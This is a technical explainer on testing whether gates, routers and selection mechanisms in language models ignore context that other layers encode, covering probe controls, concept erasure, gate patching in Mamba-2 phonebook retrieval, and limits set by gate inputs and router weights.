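# How to test whether a neural network's gate ignores context that the rest of the model encodes

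## Gates, routers and what it means for one to be blind

A gate in a neural network is a small learned part whose output scales or selects the signal of another part. Gates date back at least to the long short-term memory network, a recurrent network from 1997 that used them to control what entered its memory and what the rest of the network received from it. Many current language models also contain gates. A router is a gate that chooses which of several sub-networks, called experts, process an input. Researchers have mostly judged gates by whether the whole model improves. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared about 30 gated variants in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* and remarked that earlier work rarely examines what the gating itself does.

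A gate may ignore information that the rest of the model represents. Suppose a model reads a question and then a long document. Some of its internal vectors may reflect which passages are relevant to the question, while the gate that controls what enters memory treats every passage alike. Whether this happens depends on the gate's inputs and what it computes from them.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector called the hidden state, h. Operations such as attention mix information between tokens, so h comes to encode context as well as the token's identity. In the first layers, h mainly reflects the token's identity.

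### Four gates

The simplest case is the sigmoid gate:

g = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The weights w and the offset b are learned, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the network multiplies some other signal by g. Qiu and colleagues' gates have this form, with a separate value for each attention head or each coordinate. Only the component of h along w affects g. With w = (2, 0) and b = 0, the hidden states (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) both give g = σ(1) ≈ 0.73, whatever the second coordinate encodes.

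A top-k router produces a score for every expert. In the standard form that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out, it computes

r = Ph, output = Σ sₑ · FFNₑ(h), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

Here P is a matrix with one row per expert, FFNₑ is expert e, and the weight sₑ comes from the scores r, usually through a softmax or a normalised sigmoid. The router therefore has two outputs, the set of experts and their weights, which can depend on different inputs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a model that takes both text and images, describes an example. To even out the load, the router adds a correction to each expert's score, with one set of corrections for text tokens and another for image tokens. The corrections affect which experts are selected, but the router weights those experts' outputs using the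 uncorrected scores. If h stayed the same and only the token's label changed from text to image, the selected experts could change while every uncorrected score stayed the same. Anyone claiming that a router ignores something therefore needs to specify which output they mean.

State-space models carry a recurrent state s, a memory of fixed size that they update at every token. In the best-known family, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023), a selection gate Δ controls the update:

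Δₜ = softplus(a + Linear(xₜ)), sₜ = e^(ΔₜA) sₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

The vector xₜ represents the current token, A is negative, a is a learned offset, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) keeps Δ positive. A large Δ erases the old state and writes the current token into it, while a small Δ preserves the state and nearly skips the token. This is equivalent to a sigmoid gate, as the one-dimensional case with A = −1 and B = 1 shows. The exact update is then sₜ = e^(−Δₜ)sₜ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δₜ))xₜ. Since e^(−softplus(z)) = 1/(1 + e^z) = 1 − σ(z), it becomes sₜ = (1 − g)sₜ₋₁ + g·xₜ with g = σ(a + Linear(xₜ)). The old state does not appear in the formula for g. *Mamba-3* (2026) likewise describes the gate of Mamba-2, the intermediate version, as a projection of the current token.

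The fourth gate belongs to Engram, a memory module that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram takes the last few tokens, an n-gram such as "Princess of Wales", and uses them to look up stored vectors in large tables. The tokens alone determine which vectors come back. Engram joins these into a memory vector e, turns e into a key k = W_K e and a value v = W_V e, and compares the key with the hidden state:

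α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d )

The model then adds α·v to its hidden state. The original version first smooths α·v lightly across neighbouring tokens. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and d is the number of entries in h.

Ignoring the learned scaling inside RMSNorm, both vectors have length √d, so α = σ(√d · cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. In Cheng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model, d is 2,560, so √d is about 51. A key perpendicular to the hidden state gives α = 0.5, so a memory unrelated to the context in this sense still passes at half strength. The gate nearly shuts once the vectors point slightly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.1 giving α = 0.006. Some released models soften this curve. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Gate Decide* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with a similar memory, take a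 signed square root of the scaled product before the sigmoid, which raises α at a cosine of −0.1 to about 0.10.

### A definition of blindness

C denotes the context variable that the gate may be ignoring, such as whether a token is relevant to an earlier question or whether a retrieved memory fits the text. For a stated set of inputs S and margin ε, a gate is blind to C if |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ε for every pair of inputs (x, x′) in S that differ in C but match in everything else that affects the gate, where g(x) is the gate's output on input x. A researcher may prefer to bound the average difference, but that is a weaker claim, because the average can be small even when a few differences are large.

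The "other determinants" to hold fixed are the properties of the situation other than C: the token, its position, the retrieved memory and the length of the text. The hidden state has to be free to change with C. Every gate above is a deterministic function of its gate input, the vector or vectors it reads, so fixing the whole gate input would guarantee that no gate changed, and the finding would be uninformative.

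The margin depends on how the gate's output is used. A sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends, so a shift from σ(−6) to σ(−5) changes g by only 0.004 but multiplies the signal that gets through by 2.7. That gate would count as blind under an absolute margin of 0.01 but not under a proportional one. In a top-k router, a tiny change in scores may swap one expert for another, while a large change may leave the selection the same, so it is sensible to set the margin on the share of pairs in which the chosen experts differ.

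A gate can be blind on one set of inputs and responsive on another. Engram-27B has memory modules at layers 2 and 15 with four gates in each, so it computes eight gate values for every token. A result for one gate on short English questions is weak evidence about the other seven, or about how the gates behave on code.

### Four things that are easy to mistake for blindness

A gate that gives the same value on every input satisfies the definition for any C. Wang and colleagues call this a "dead router". If a router's weights had no component along the directions in which hidden states vary, its scores would not depend on the data. They saw no such router in openly released models and suspect that a model with one would perform too badly for anyone to release it. A claim that a gate is blind to a particular C needs evidence that the gate varies with something else on the same inputs, because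 a constant gate's blindness is not specific to C.

A gate's values may vary with C without affecting the model's output, because the signal the gate controls may be close to zero or later layers may compensate. Such a gate is idle rather than blind, and the two faults need different experiments. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) distinguishes whether gate values change with the input from whether the model's output depends on each value staying with the input that produced it. (Whether the model actually skips any computation is a third question.) If a researcher scrambles the gate's values and the model's answers don't change, that doesn't show that the gate ignores C, since the gate may vary with C but be idle.

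Using C badly is different from ignoring it. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) describes a small Engram-style model whose gate responded to n-gram frequency, but in an unhelpful direction. It kept favouring frequent n-grams over rare ones after the model had become worse at predicting at the frequent ones.

The hardest case to spot is a gate that follows a variable that merely correlates with C in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues found that gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tend to be small for common phrases and large for rare names. For one group of lookups, on questions about obscure entities, the rank correlation between the gate and how often a table row comes up was −0.40. In "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". A gate that responded only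 to the phrase's rarity would produce much the same pattern, and would appear to track whether the memory was useful for answering the question. A test can distinguish rarity from usefulness only if it changes how useful the memory is while keeping the phrase the same.

### The argument, and the question of cause

The claim that a gate ignores context which the rest of the model encodes rests on three premises:

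1. Some part of the model encodes C.
2. The gate's output does not change with C.
3. The test would have caught a change that matters.

If no part of the model encodes C, the gate has nothing to ignore, and any fault lies with the model as a whole. The premise about the gate is blindness as defined above. The premise about the test, which researchers most easily leave out, is that the procedure would have detected a response large enough to matter. Without that premise, finding no clear change in the gate is weak evidence of blindness. An experiment on a dozen noisy examples will usually find no clear change, and so will one whose manipulation never altered C inside the model.

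Even when all three premises hold, they don't explain why the gate is blind. C may be absent from the gate's input, or it may be present but unused.

A gate's design can keep context from reaching it. In its first several layers, the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) picks experts by a predefined hash of the token's ID, where other layers use a learned router, so the surrounding text cannot alter the choice. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, note that earlier inputs likewise cannot affect a selection gate that depends only on the current input. They studied a single recurrent layer on its own, though. In a full model, lower layers may already have put context into the current token's vector, so whether context reaches a gate often depends on the gate's depth. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found in Mamba-2 models that a token's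 relevance became decodable from its representation several layers before it became decodable from the gates.

Unread information is present in the gate's input, but in a form to which the gate's weights do not respond. The second coordinate in the small example above is unread because w has a zero there. A router also ignores a direction if moving h along it raises every expert's score by the same amount, since neither the ranking nor the softmax changes. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training, that a penalty for uneven use of experts pushes a router to ignore, in this way, any direction that all hidden states share. Information can also be present in a form that a linear gate cannot use, for instance when C depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign.

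The remedy depends on why the gate is blind. If the information is absent from the gate's input, the gate needs a different input or a different place in the network. Zattra and colleagues' alternative computes the gate from the previous recurrent state, g = σ(w ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + b), where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, so the same token can get a different gate value after a different history. If the information is present but unread, new weights may be enough. Blindness to C needs no remedy when the task doesn't require C. On a task where the model must copy some tokens and skip others, the same team found that the gate without access to history did better, because the token itself largely determines whether to store it.

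### Why a stated purpose is not evidence

Engram's gate is a good test case because its designers clearly stated its purpose. Cheng and colleagues observe that a looked-up vector does not depend on context and may be wrong, either because a phrase has several meanings or because two phrases share a table row. They designed the gate to handle such errors, writing that it "tends toward zero" and suppresses the noise if the retrieved memory contradicts the current context. Chen and colleagues repeat this statement when describing how the module works, as does Lin, but the repetition adds no evidence.

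The formula allows this behaviour but does not guarantee it, because training adjusts W_K only to improve next-token prediction. The hidden states at some layer may share a large common component, as Wang and colleagues found in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model without Engram. If the learned keys varied mainly along that component, the product of h and k would depend almost entirely on k. The gate would then open for some phrases and close for others, but it would be blind to whether the phrase fitted the text, even though the formula includes h. A negative product also does not imply a contradiction. All the gate values that Chen and colleagues show for the *Pianoplayers* question are below 0.5, so the product is negative even at the title, where the gate is most open.

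Cheng and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence about the gate. First, when they removed context-aware gating from a smaller model, the loss on held-out text rose by one of the largest amounts among the components they tested. The gate is evidently useful, but it could be useful just by screening out unhelpful phrases. Second, they displayed gate values over sample sentences, where the gate opened at the ends of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Of the eight values for each token, they showed those that correlated most strongly with such patterns, and they noted that not every branch was interpretable. The displayed values fit their account, but they fit equally well with a gate that recognises stock phrases and ignores everything earlier in the text, since none of the examples they describe pairs a memory with a context that contradicts it.

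Chen and colleagues' measurements come closer to testing Cheng and colleagues' claim. For one table row that the model reads at "a good", they summed the squares of the four gates in layer 15 and got 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason". But the memory vector in this model joins 24 rows, and the rows for three- and four-token phrases differ between "to a good" and "is a good". The key therefore changed along with the context, and either could have caused the difference in the gates. A test of the claim would have to keep all 24 rows the same and change only the earlier text, so that the same memory fits the text in one case and contradicts it in the other.

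## Showing that the model encodes the quantity and that it reaches the gate

Evidence that some part of a model encodes C usually comes from a probe, a small predictor trained to recover a quantity from a model's internal activity. The researcher runs the model on many inputs with known values of C, records the hidden state at one layer and token, and fits the predictor to the resulting pairs while the model's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no quantity the simplest choice is a linear probe:

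p(C = 1) = σ(θ·h + b)

Training picks the θ and b that make the probe's output best match the labels. The probe has the same formula as the sigmoid gate, so a linear probe on a gate's input tests whether any weights would let a gate of that form follow C. It doesn't test the gate's actual weights, which the model learned by predicting text.

Researchers report a probe's score as accuracy or as AUC, the probability that a random example with C = 1 outscores a random example with C = 0. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. AUC does not depend on how common C = 1 is, which helps when only one entry in a long list is relevant, but a high AUC can overstate how well the probe picks out that entry. With one relevant entry among 150, an AUC of 0.95 means about seven irrelevant entries outscore the relevant one on average.

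A probe's accuracy needs a sensible baseline. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed models for which of 25 possible tasks a prompt had assigned to a named entity. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time. But each prompt contained just six of the tasks, so a probe that detected only which tasks appeared would be right 17% of the time. They used 17% as their baseline.

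### Controls for the probe

A probe's score is valid only on inputs that were not used to train it. The split should keep whole prompts together, because tokens from the same prompt share a context that a probe can learn to recognise. Ravulapalli and Chadha also used differently worded prompts for training, validation and testing. Choosing a layer requires separate data too. They set aside one of their older plots because it showed whichever layer had scored best on the test set.

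A probe can score well on held-out data even if the hidden state doesn't represent C, because the probe may compute C from other information in the hidden state. For example, a layer that records only which words the text contains may still hold everything needed to compute relevance. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

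Their remedy is the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's score is therefore poor evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

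Control tasks are still a standard baseline, as in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but they have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task differs in kind from the real one, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, so the best model for the control task only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the representations came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily word identity can be recovered from the representation, as well as on the probe.

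Another option is to measure how much effort a probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Voita and Titov, measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a layer from that work where accuracy was similar on the real and control tasks (97.5% and 91.9%), but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits.

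The original control task uses random labels that depend only on the word, so it tests whether a probe could score well just by recognising words. Recognising words doesn't help a probe predict a context quantity if the same name is relevant in one prompt and irrelevant in the next. More plausible shortcuts are an entry's position in the list or its distance from the question. A better control would, for example, assign a random label to each position and check how well the probe learns those labels. If it learns them easily, and position correlates with relevance in the data, then a high score for relevance may only reflect position.

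An untrained-model baseline tests whether a probe's score depends on what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context, through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on the result tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 on the random network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the random network relied much more on recognising words. The small gap in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo's second layer learned little about grammar. The same problem affects comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). A difference between two layers' probe scores can thus reflect how easily the probe can use a shortcut, such as recognising words, on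 each layer.

### What a linear gate can read

A probe with hidden layers can also recover a quantity that a gate cannot. Suppose h has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and C = 1 when their signs match. A small nonlinear probe recovers C perfectly, but a linear probe cannot, because the average hidden state is (0, 0) whether C is 0 or 1.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear predictor of C can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state differs between the values of C. The theorem applies directly to gates that compute a weighted sum of h. If the average h is the same for every value of C, so is the average of w·h + b, whatever the weights.

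This does not quite make such a gate blind, for two reasons. First, the sigmoid comes after the sum, so the gate's average can differ between cases even when the sum's average does not. With w = (1, 1) and b = −2 in the example above, the gate is 0.5 or 0.02 when the signs match, which averages about 0.26, and 0.12 when they differ. Second, equal averages do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1 have the same average as four zeros, but a random pick from the first group is higher than zero only a quarter of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.25. A researcher who wants to rule out a linear response to C should therefore compare the averages as well as the AUC.

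The probe should match the form of the gate. For a Mamba selection gate or a router's score, use of a linear probe is appropriate, trained on the vector the gate reads, recorded after any normalisation. For Engram's gate, whether the memory fits the text depends on how h relates to the memory vector e, so a probe on h alone may fail even though the gate receives the necessary information. The matching probe is bilinear, with score hᵀMe for a learned matrix M.

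It helps to probe for C both at the component that supposedly encodes it and at the gate's own input, using the same examples and the same kind of probe. These two places can be many layers apart. In Engram-27B, a probe at layer 20 would reveal little about the gates at layer 2, where h still mostly reflects the token's identity. If C is decodable at the component but not at the gate's input, it has probably not reached the gate in a form the gate could use. If C is decodable at both, the gate has access to it, and the remaining question is whether the gate responds to it.

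### Encoding is not use

A probe that passes every control still shows only that C is available. Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it and measuring how much the model's performance drops. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this test to BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final hidden states, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated both steps on what remained until new classifiers did barely better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered states.

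Any change to a hidden state may do harm, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they restored the erased labels and retrained the prediction layer to see whether losing the property could account for the damage.

Probes decoded coarse part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) with 92% accuracy. Erasing the tags cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Probes also detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but erasing this property left word prediction accuracy almost unchanged (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-start result shows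 that a property can be decodable without the model's next step depending on it.

INLP's weakness was that it removed too much. From BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states, it removed 264 directions for the coarse tags and 738 for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role. LEACE avoids this by using the theorem about averages. It rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the subspace in which the class averages differ, and undoes the scaling. For a yes-or-no quantity, LEACE removes a single direction. Mean projection is a simpler method that removes one direction per class, running from the average of the other classes to that class's average.

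In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties with all three methods. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in per cent after each erasure and, in brackets, its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Without any erasure, accuracy was 94.1%.

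| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part-of-speech tags | Coarse part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, rerun | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the rerun, INLP failed its control for two of the three properties because random removal did more damage than targeted removal. With the newer methods, targeted removal did more damage every time, and random removal did almost none. These results are better evidence for the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are much smaller. The drop for dependency labels was 87 points in the original study and 7 with LEACE. Dependency labels appeared to matter most in the original study, but fine part-of-speech tags did with either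 newer method.

The choice of eraser can also change where in the network a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE, which removed 17, did the most at layer 11. Linear probes for part of speech do best in layers earlier than 11. The layer with the best probe score for C may therefore not be the layer where the model uses C.

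Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries, so the clearest case of a property that is encoded but unused still rests on INLP. But removing too much tends to exaggerate damage, so INLP is unlikely to have masked a large effect. A better reason for caution is that the result concerns only the final word-prediction step, with the word visible in the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did. Whether a property counts as unused depends on which part of the model is tested, since a gate could still use a property that the output layer ignores.

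Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe does. They found that BERT uses a linear encoding of singular and plural to choose verb forms, but encodes number in separate subspaces for nouns and for verbs. A probe may therefore find a direction that a given computation doesn't use. If a gate does not respond to the probe's direction, it may still depend on C through another direction.

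For a gate, the natural version of the test is to erase C only from the copy of h that the gate reads, then compare the change in g with the change caused by random removal. This avoids inferring the gate's behaviour from damage to the model's answers. Erasure still removes everything that varies linearly with C in the data, so if relevant phrases also tend to be rare, g will change even if the gate responds only to rarity.

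### Relevance in a Mamba phonebook

Yarden and colleagues combined probes with direct changes to the gates. Mamba models retrieve facts from long texts less reliably than transformers do, and the usual explanation is that their fixed-size state fills up. To avoid this, the researchers named a person at the start of the prompt, before a phonebook of names with random ten-digit numbers. The prompt then asks for that person's number, so a model that can tell which entry matters needs to keep only one. Here C is whether an entry belongs to the named person.

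Each prompt also had a flagged version, which differed only in having the word "target" in front of the correct entry. Because the flag is next to the entry, the model doesn't have to use a name hundreds of tokens earlier to infer which entry is correct.

The experiments used two Mamba-2 models: Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter general model, which has 56 layers, and Mistral's Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter code model with 64 layers. In both, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and each layer has 128 gates, one per head. The main experiments used 150 phonebook entries for the Nvidia model and 400 for Codestral, which was more accurate.

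Without the flag, accuracy fell steadily as the phonebook grew. The flag more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phonebooks, and Codestral improved in the same way. To find out whether the model was failing to store the answer or failing to retrieve it, the researchers replaced each phone number with one of 20 professions and trained linear probes to read the profession from the recurrent state after the model had processed the entry. When the entry had a flag, the probes could decode the profession from earlier layers and more accurately. The state has about a million numbers, so each probe had about 21 million weights, which would make a single score hard to trust. But the probes were the same size with and without the flag, so capacity alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The problem evidently starts when the model writes to its state.

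Next they trained a separate linear probe at each layer to distinguish the target entry from the others, using the hidden state at the last digit of each number. They used 400 prompts to train each probe and another 100 to measure its AUC. Relevance was decodable within one or two layers with the flag, but without it the AUC levelled off only after nearly ten. They then trained the same kind of probe on each layer's 128 gate values. In both versions, the gate probes' AUC began to rise near the layer where relevance first became decodable from the hidden state, and climbed over roughly the next ten layers.

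Probes cannot show that the gates cause the failure, so the researchers also changed the gates. They ran the flagged and unflagged versions of a prompt, recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the target number, and substituted the flagged run's values into the unflagged run. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. The reverse substitution lowered accuracy on the flagged prompts to the unflagged level. The ten tokens are a small part of the prompt, but the swap replaces 71,680 gate values across all heads and layers of the Nvidia model.

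In another experiment they multiplied the unflagged gates at those ten digits by a constant. A large enough factor gave nearly perfect accuracy, and a factor below one could bring it close to zero. They call this oracle scaling because it requires knowing which entry is right. This shows that the gates have enough control over the state to solve the task. It is weaker evidence about what goes wrong in the unmodified model, since writing the right answer more strongly would probably help a recurrent memory whatever the cause of its errors.

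Finally, they patched cumulatively by depth, replacing the gates in layer 1, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on to the top. Each step gave a small gain, and the gains built up across a continuous stretch of early and middle layers. Relevance was already decodable from the hidden state in that stretch, but the gates in the earlier part of it did not yet adequately reflect relevance. Patching the whole hidden state at the same tokens, which also alters the other parts of the state update, gave a very similar curve. Yarden and colleagues conclude that poorly set gates are the main problem in those layers, and that the gates reflect relevance only in later layers than the representations do.

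### Do the gates really lag?

The comparison favors the hidden-state probes, which use 4,096 numbers while the gate probes use 128. Before the softplus, the gates are a linear function of the layer's input, d = Wx, where W has 128 rows. A linear probe on them computes θ·(Wx) = (Wᵀθ)·x, which is a linear probe on x whose weights must be a linear combination of those rows. Apart from noise in fitting, the best linear gate probe can therefore equal the best hidden-state probe but never beat it.

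A simple model can estimate how large a gap could arise just because the gates read few directions. Rescale the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, and suppose that relevant and irrelevant entries form two bell-shaped clouds whose centres lie D standard deviations apart. The best linear probe then has an AUC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gates read 128 of the 4,096 directions, chosen at random, they retain on average 1/32 of the squared distance, so D shrinks by a factor of about 5.7. At a layer where D = 6, a probe on the hidden state has an AUC above 0.999 and a probe on the gates has 0.77. At a deeper layer where D = 17, the AUCs are about 1 and 0.98. The separation grows in both between these layers, but the hidden state's AUC has almost no room to rise, so a plot of AUC by depth would make the gates appear to catch up several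 layers late.

These figures are only an illustration, and real hidden states are less tidy. The gate probe's result would still be accurate in such a case, because the gates would carry less information about relevance. But it would be wrong to treat the gap as a delay or as specific to gates, because any 128 numbers computed from the hidden state might show it.

A dimension-matched control would help separate these possibilities. It would project each hidden state onto 128 random directions, train the same probe on the result, and repeat this for many draws. If the random projections lagged as much as the gates did, the reduced dimension would be enough to explain the lag. If relevance was decodable from them several layers earlier, the gates' weights would have to emphasise other directions. Yarden and colleagues report no such control. Ravulapalli and Chadha set a useful precedent. Their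 probe often recovered the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, which could suggest that the model loses the answer on the way to its output. To test this, they fitted matched decoders to the final hidden state and to the model's scores for the candidate answers, on the same trials. On 193 errors by a fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model, they detected no advantage for the hidden state.

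One of the phonebook comparisons avoids this problem because the gate probes for flagged and unflagged prompts have the same 128 inputs, so dimension can't explain the later rise without the flag. This supports the slightly different claim that the gates reflect relevance later when the model has to infer it from distant text. The comparison is also evidence against the lag fully explaining poor retrieval, because the gates took about ten layers to catch up in the flagged prompts too, and the model did much better on those. Both results are consistent with relevance appearing later in the hidden state when there is no flag, then taking about as many layers to show up in the gates.

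Patching partly addresses the concern about weak probes, since it uses no probe. Replacing the early and middle gates in the unflagged prompts raised accuracy, but it should have made little difference if those gates had already been well set. The gates in those layers therefore differ between the flagged and unflagged versions in a way that matters for retrieval. Patching the hidden state added little beyond this, so the important difference is unlikely to lie in the other parts of the update.

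Patching does not show that the gates were ignoring a signal available to them. The replacement values come from a run in which the hidden state contained traces of the word "target", so the gates may have opened because of that word rather than because the entry matched the question. In the unflagged run, the hidden state at the same layer may have encoded relevance along a direction that the gates do not read, or too weakly to affect them much. Patching would raise accuracy in either case. Flagging the wrong entry would help separate the effect of the word from the effect of the match. If the gates opened for a flagged entry that did not match the question, they would be responding to the word, and their values in the flagged run would be weak evidence of how they respond to relevance that the model infers without a flag.

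## What the gate's inputs and weights rule out

Some gates can't respond to a context quantity C because of how the network is built. Listing every vector the gate reads and checking whether C can affect any of them shows this without sampling the gate's outputs. No context quantity can affect the token-ID hash in *DeepSeek-V4*, and a selection gate that reads only the current input can't respond to anything held only in the recurrent state.

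### A task that an input gate cannot solve

Zattra and colleagues proved that this restriction can put a task out of reach. In the induction-head task, a trigger token appears twice, and the model must output whichever token followed it the first time. A token is worth storing only if the trigger came just before it, which the token itself does not reveal. The theorem covers any recurrence whose state is a single number and whose coefficients depend only on the current token:

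sₜ = a(xₜ)·sₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ), with −1 < a(xₜ) < 1

The model computes its output by comparing its final state with a threshold. For five-token sequences made up of a trigger T and two ordinary tokens X and Y, no choice of a, b and starting state gives the correct output for every sequence.

The proof uses sequences whose final states no threshold can separate by answer. Suppose a(X) = −0.5. Then the final state after TYXXT, where the answer is Y, lies halfway between the final states after TXXYT and TXYXT, where the answer is X. Any threshold that puts the latter two states on one side puts the first there too. For other values of a(X) from −1 to 0, the first state is still a weighted average of the other two, with different weights. The same argument works with X and Y swapped.

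In Mamba the factor that multiplies the old state is always positive, so the case where a(X) and a(Y) are both positive matters more. It takes five sequences. If a = 0.5 for all three tokens, and each string stands for the final state it produces,

(3·TXYYT + 1·YYTXT + 3·YXTXT) / 7 = (4·YXTYT + 3·TYXXT) / 7

The answer is X for every sequence on the left and Y for every sequence on the right. For any b and any starting state, an average of the X states equals an average of the Y states, so again no threshold works.

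A gate that reads the previous state can solve the task with a one-number state, for any vocabulary and length. The gate is g = σ(sₜ₋₁), and the state updates as sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + g·(xₜ − sₜ₋₁). For a small vocabulary and short sequences, the state could start at −10, with the trigger represented by e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) and the other tokens by −22, −23 and so on. The gate starts almost shut, at about 0.00005, but the trigger is so large that even this fraction of it raises the state to about 138. That opens the gate, so the next token overwrites the state. If that token is −22, the gate shuts again, and the second trigger moves the state by only 0.001.

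Zattra and colleagues also trained larger versions on sequences of 128 tokens with a vocabulary of 1,024. The input gate reached 0.53% accuracy, the state gate 83.6%, and a gate that read both 99.6%. These scores alone are weak evidence that input gating cannot do the task, because training can fail for other reasons. For example, adding a learned offset to the state gate made a good solution harder to find. Accuracy fell to 32.7% when the gate had the offset from the start of training, but reached 99.4% when the researchers trained without the offset first and then added it.

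The theorem has a narrow scope. Zattra and colleagues cite other work in which wider input-controlled models with additional structure solve the task. Mamba also runs a convolution over neighbouring tokens before its recurrence, which can carry the trigger into the next token's vector. An argument based on the gate's wiring therefore has to start from the gate's inputs in the full model, including everything upstream of it.

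### Directions a router does not read

If C does reach the gate's input, the next step is to examine the weights. The router computes its scores as r = Ph, where h is the D-dimensional hidden state. The null space of P is the set of directions v for which Pv = 0, so moving h along any of them leaves every score unchanged. With E experts, P has rank at most E, so its null space has at least D − E dimensions.

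Adding the same amount to every score also leaves a softmax or a top-k choice unchanged, so subtracting the average row of P from each row doesn't affect the router's output. This leaves at most E − 1 directions that can affect it. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) examined four models with 32, 64, 16 and 62 experts and counted 31, 63, 15 and 61 such directions. Keeping only the hidden state's components along those directions reproduced every choice of experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts and a 2,880-dimensional hidden state, so its router responds to at most 31 directions, about 1% of the total.

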